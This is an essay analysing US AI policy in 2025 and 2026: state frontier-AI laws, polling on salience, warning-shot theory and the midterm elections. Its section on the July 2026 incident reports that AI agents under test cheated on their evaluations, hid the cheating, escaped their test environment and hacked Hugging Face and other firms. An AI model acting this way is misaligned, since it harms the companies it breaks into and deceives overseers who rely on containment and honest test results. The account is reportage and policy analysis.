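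Public opinion did not change that night, so it cannot explain the sudden collapse, though it may explain why defecting was safe. The vote fits Arnold's theory that legislators avoid recorded votes an opponent could use against them, and bereaved parents were already campaigning publicly against the measure. But federalism would predict much the same result, because governors and attorneys general tend to defend their states' powers on any subject. Status quo bias also favored the majority this time, since it only had to keep the existing laws.

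Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn to add it to the annual defence bill. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* reported 57 percent against and 19 percent in favour. Congress left preemption out again, but in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, which did not need a vote in Congress, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

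### Frontier-AI laws in three states

The states that the moratorium would have restrained kept legislating. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both became law in late 2025. They cover frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The Illinois legislature followed, sending SB 315 to the governor on 26 June 2026.

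In California, state senator Scott Wiener sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers, and SB 53 was based largely on that idea. Public support does not explain why Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second, since polls commissioned by supporters had found majorities for SB 1047 too, and the main change was in the proposal itself.

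New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. Legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. In both states, the sponsors persisted and the governor obtained a milder text. Voters' support may have encouraged the sponsors, but the order of events does not suggest that it decided the outcome.

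*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the Illinois bill passed the House unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said the harms were no longer theoretical and cited an "AI-inspired" mass shooting, an attack on a water utility that used AI, and an Anthropic model that the company had called too powerful a cyberweapon to release. Didech was presenting these as the kind of accumulation that DeLeo and colleagues associate with policy windows, though none was a national disaster.

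The advocacy group Secure AI helped write the Illinois bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. An OpenAI representative told a state Senate committee that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction. The companies wanted a federal framework, but they preferred matching state laws to a patchwork. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard.

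This is close to what Culpepper would expect of an issue that few voters follow, though the industry did not get everything it wanted. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the bill's most novel requirement, an annual audit by an independent third party, but the legislature kept it. Scott Wisor of Secure AI pointed out that auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company could therefore pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

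These three cases are not enough to measure the effect of public opinion. Democrats governed all three states, and a comparison would also have to include states with less public support for AI rules, or states with the same support but no such law.

### Would higher salience help?

If voters' views had little influence on these laws, advocates could try to make voters care more. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, recommend this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that elites and the technology lobby decide policy when the public ranks an issue low. To find out which warnings would mobilise people, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages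 about human extinction did worst.

The method ranks messages against each other, so even the top-ranked message may not move anyone to act. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely thought of politics as the answer and often felt that retraining was up to them. Internet searches provide better evidence of the effect of concrete harms. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 with news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots.

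Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a more demanding test on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned respondents to read a fictitious politician's statement about the economic effects of automation and AI, or no statement at all. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three real petitions on the website Change.org. Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted intervention and 45 percent were willing to sign. The statements changed these shares as follows, in percentage points:

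| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant effect |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, which would help explain why parties avoid the subject. The result for the pessimistic statement is awkward for campaigners. The statement warned about jobs, the theme that came first in the message test, and it increased support for intervention without making people more willing to sign a petition. Only about 3 percent of the sample signed one, and a follow-up about two months later found no lasting effect on policy views.

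But the experiment is weaker evidence about salience than its title implies. Everyone, including the comparison group, had already answered questions about AI and jobs before the statements appeared. The experiment therefore tested what a politician's argument adds once people are thinking about AI, not the effect of getting them to think about it. A single written statement is also a poor proxy for months of news coverage. Finally, the drop in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear view of AI's effects beforehand, and they may simply have become less sure what to ask for.

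Leicht's *Seductive Salience* objects instead that such campaigns might succeed. He argues that once an aspect of AI becomes a major political issue, policy on it will follow the public's mood about prices, jobs and big business, whatever the merits of the proposals, and politicians will attach AI to causes they already support. That is tolerable when the aim is to block a proposal, because its opponents need to agree only that they dislike it. The moratorium's opponents ranged from Nashville musicians to people who fear human extinction, and they have since found it much harder to agree on what the law should say. Leicht thinks a clumsy rule on frontier safety can be worse than none, so he would keep that issue low-profile and let specialists and companies work out a compromise.

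An obvious objection is that companies have no reason to compromise while voters are not paying attention. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found nearly 170 percent more people lobbying Congress on AI than three years earlier, although some of them represent non-profits. Leicht answers that companies should fear what an angry public would impose later, and that advocates of regulation are well funded and well connected, unlike the small groups that once fought the tobacco industry.

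His bargain therefore works only if companies fear the public attention he wants to postpone. If they doubt that voters will ever care about AI, they can wait. The Illinois law gives his argument some support, since two leading developers backed binding rules before AI had become a deciding issue for most voters. But Congress had passed no comparable law by June 2026, and the companies' main federal effort in 2025 was to stop states from regulating AI.

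High salience does not always produce careless law. The oil-tanker rules that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill were detailed, partly because drafts already existed. Leicht recommends similar preparation for AI's effects on jobs, which he expects to attract public attention even if nobody campaigns for it.

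## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and the November election

The moratorium vote and the state laws all came before July 2026, when an AI accident first held national attention. OpenAI was testing its models' skill at cyberattacks, with safeguards deliberately left off. During the test, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of the closed test environment and broke into the systems of several other companies, including Hugging Face. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July.

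Chris Painter, who runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it, and the break-in was an offshoot of that larger effort.

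### Was it a focusing event?

The incident fits Birkland's definition better than the launch of ChatGPT did. It was sudden, since neither company knew at first what the agents were doing. It was also rare, at least in mid-July, but on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding. More reports like this could make such breaches seem routine, or together they could help open a policy window.

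The breach was worrying mostly because of what it revealed about future risks. "These are our warning shots," Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, told the senators. OpenAI's spokesperson also called the incident a warning about the risks of more capable AI, a bigger concession than the nuclear industry made after Three Mile Island.

The match is weakest on Birkland's fourth condition, that the harm falls on a definable place or group. The known victims were a few technology companies, and the potential victims are everyone who depends on a computer network. No group is comparable to the Alaskan fishing towns of 1989. Another condition is that officials and the public learn of the event together. Hugging Face's notice probably reached both at about the same time, but it left out the politically important fact that an AI company's own agents were responsible.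 OpenAI supplied that fact later, after it had some time to prepare its account.

### Bills, inquiries and a voluntary accord

Bills appeared almost at once, including the Secure AI Development Act, which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced on the day of OpenAI's admission. It would set up a framework for testing frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Warner's staff almost certainly drafted the bill before the announcement, so it looks more like one of Kingdon's ready-made proposals than a product of the breach.

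The breach is more clearly linked to the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan 2026) describes the breach as the trigger. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, and to report incidents. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a system capable of "catastrophic harm". Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced another bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, which would create federal oversight of frontier AI, but its only obvious link to the breach is the timing.

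Other groups drew different lessons. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion with help from GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Nvidia cited this when it launched an alliance of companies to argue that defenders need open tools. At the time, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on such Chinese models. Watchdog organisations asked Congress to investigate OpenAI. Birkland's 1998 article would predict this kind of contest over what an event means.

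The Senate's inquiries came seven weeks later. On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models' risks. Both cited the attack. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) adds that lawmakers also seemed to be reacting to the resignation that week of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said the leading companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. His resignation may explain the timing of the inquiries.

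Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, pointed out that criminal law usually requires proof of human intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own. He urged senators to consider strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, for cases where agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. On 29 September, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California over the breach, asking for an injunction instead of damages.

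On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes independent audits. The accord specifies no consequences for companies that break it, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign reporting. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

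The White House was already in advanced talks with the companies about voluntary standards on 1 July, following an executive order in June, so the Accord cannot simply be credited to the breach. The breach may have made the companies more willing to accept audits, but the order of events doesn't show that it did.

Congress has enacted nothing comparable. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. The House was in recess until November. 商傳媒 wrote on 9 October that Congress had still passed no AI regulation, and Congress appears to have passed no frontier-AI law since. Illinois enacted a frontier-AI law that summer, but the governor signed it on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face's disclosure.

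### Does AI regulation need a warning shot?

Many people who worry about catastrophic AI risk expect governments to act only after a warning shot, and some openly hope for one. Chernobyl is probably their best example. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, fallout spread across much of Europe, and within five months governments had agreed to binding treaties on early notification of nuclear accidents and on mutual assistance. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had staff who knew how to draft such agreements, and counted the Soviet Union as a member. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan.

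The response to ozone depletion took longer. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers fought regulation for a decade. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then the UN Environment Programme had built a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont, an important opponent of regulation, had come to support it after developing profitable substitutes.

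Comparisons of these cases with others, such as COVID-19, suggest five conditions that help a warning shot produce an international agreement:

- An institution with technical expertise can already bring governments together.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments have political incentives to cooperate.
- A workable solution is available.

The only condition that the Hugging Face breach clearly meets is the one about cause, because OpenAI admitted responsibility. Rules for testing and shutdown exist in draft, but AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the United States and China have strong reasons to compete. The list is a rough guide, because it rests on a few famous cases and its conditions overlap. It also concerns treaties, whereas Congress did not need foreign victims or an international agency to pass the Oil Pollution Act.

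Some AI safety campaigners think waiting for a disaster is both callous and mistaken. They argue that an event works as a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it means. Suppose an AI system that controlled hospital equipment killed several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals would report the deaths separately and blame power cuts or faulty updates, and much of the public would settle on an explanation before investigators found the real one. A near miss is even easier to dismiss, because nothing terrible happened. On this view, advocates have to do the same slow work of persuasion whether or not an accident is coming.

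Research on disasters mostly supports the skeptics, since many events bring bad publicity and nothing more. But accidents may still be useful to people who have prepared. The Hugging Face breach, for example, gave Hawley and Van Hollen an occasion to demand answers.

A more hopeful argument is that AI, unlike earlier hazards, threatens those in power. Politicians could wait for an oil spill before acting without risking their own lives. But a single AI disaster could kill them along with everyone else, possibly with no smaller accident first, so once they understand the danger, they should treat it like a threat of war. Governments recognised what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one.

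I would expect the nuclear comparison to trouble its supporters, though.

After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament, but they failed to agree on terms and built thousands of warheads. Fear of a weapon can lead a country to try to get it first. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, raised the same worry at the September hearing when she said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. Senators who accept that AI is dangerous can therefore still disagree about whether to slow it down.

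### What voters said about AI

The midterm elections on 3 November offered a test of how salient AI regulation was to voters. Majorities in both parties supported it. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans backed stricter government regulation of AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 people by the University of Southern California, in which 76 percent of respondents and 68 percent of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

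Such questions include no tradeoff, but adding one made little difference. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

The importance of AI to voters is much harder to measure, because poll results depend on the question asked. The table uses polling from Pew Research Center (2026), AP-NORC and Gallup (both via EconoTimes), Reuters/Ipsos (via Lange, 2026, *Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections*), and the Republican polling firm Cygnal (via Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

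| Pollster and date | What people answered | AI or data centres | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 6–12 July | "What one issue would you most like to hear the candidates" discuss (open-ended) | AI: under 4% | Cost of living: 15% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Which issues were among the most important in their vote | AI: 35% | Economy: 85% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | How important each issue was to their vote for Congress | Data-centre construction: 30% "extremely important" | Iran: 47% |
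| Reuters/Ipsos, 29 October–2 November | How important it was to limit data-centre construction | 42% "very important" or most important | Keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports: 38% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | AI: 1%, the lowest of the options | – |

Cygnal's 1 percent means that hardly anyone chose a candidate mainly because of AI, which is the most important fact for a politician deciding whether to fear these voters. The other 99 percent were not necessarily indifferent, since someone who ranked AI third, behind prices and health care, could count towards AP-NORC's 35 percent but not Cygnal's 1 percent. The 42 percent is less informative, partly because it concerns buildings instead of AI safety, and partly because people tend to rate most issues as important when they don't have to choose among them.

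None of these figures shows whether the breach raised AI's salience. Pew's survey ended four days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and later pollsters asked different questions. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, but the change is within the poll's margin of error.

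Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staffers in the spring. Only 6 percent put AI or data centres among the three issues that would be most important to voters, compared with 93 percent for the cost of living. Cygnal's result gives them little reason to change their minds.

### Why opponents of data centres won

On the same day, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted development or expressed opposition to it, and rejected 13 proposals to support construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a requirement to review data centres and other developments.

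These results are compatible with Cygnal's 1 percent because a ballot measure asks voters about a single issue, while a choice between candidates involves many. In the voting model that Wlezien started from, an issue with a small weight barely affects the choice between two candidates. But someone who picks a representative because of fuel prices can still vote against a data centre on the same ballot. The measure's result depends on which way most voters lean, however low they rank the issue.

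Data centres also have a definable location, which the Hugging Face breach lacked. Residents worried about electricity bills, water and the environment, and people in Cygnal's focus groups described the buildings as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Quinnipiac found that 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to EconoTimes. Party seems to have mattered little. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw few differences between Democratic and Republican areas that voted for restrictions.

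The 40 victories are still weak evidence of a national mandate. Places hold such votes when a project or organised opposition already exists, so the 41 contests are not a random sample of the country. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned that some areas want the investment. A town that blocks a data centre has not expressed a view on audits or testing models before release, although distrust of technology companies may underlie support for all three.

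### The new Congress and the veto

Bills that the old Congress has not passed lapse when the new one takes over on 3 January 2027, so sponsors of the Warner, Lieu–Moran and FRONTIER bills would have to reintroduce them. Trump, who supports rapid AI development, is still president, and his term runs until January 2029. If he vetoed an AI bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Many Republicans would have to vote against a president of their own party.

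Polls suggest that their voters would tolerate this, but not that they would demand it. Most Republicans want stricter rules, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that only 29 percent of them considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 53 percent of Democrats. Republican senators did break with the White House over the moratorium in 2025, but only to keep existing state laws.

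The possibility of a veto therefore matters well before any bill reaches the president. Sponsors have reason to write a bill Trump would sign, and they could model it on the Accord, making the Accord's audits compulsory and adding penalties. The White House could reply that companies that meet the December deadlines need no law. It might also ask Congress to preempt state laws in return for its support.

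Sponsors could also attach AI rules to a bill that the president wants for other reasons. The House version of the annual defence bill, which passed in July by 216 votes to 212, would create a system for reporting AI incidents across the Pentagon, with protection for whistleblowers. The system would not cover an incident at a private company such as OpenAI unless the military was involved.
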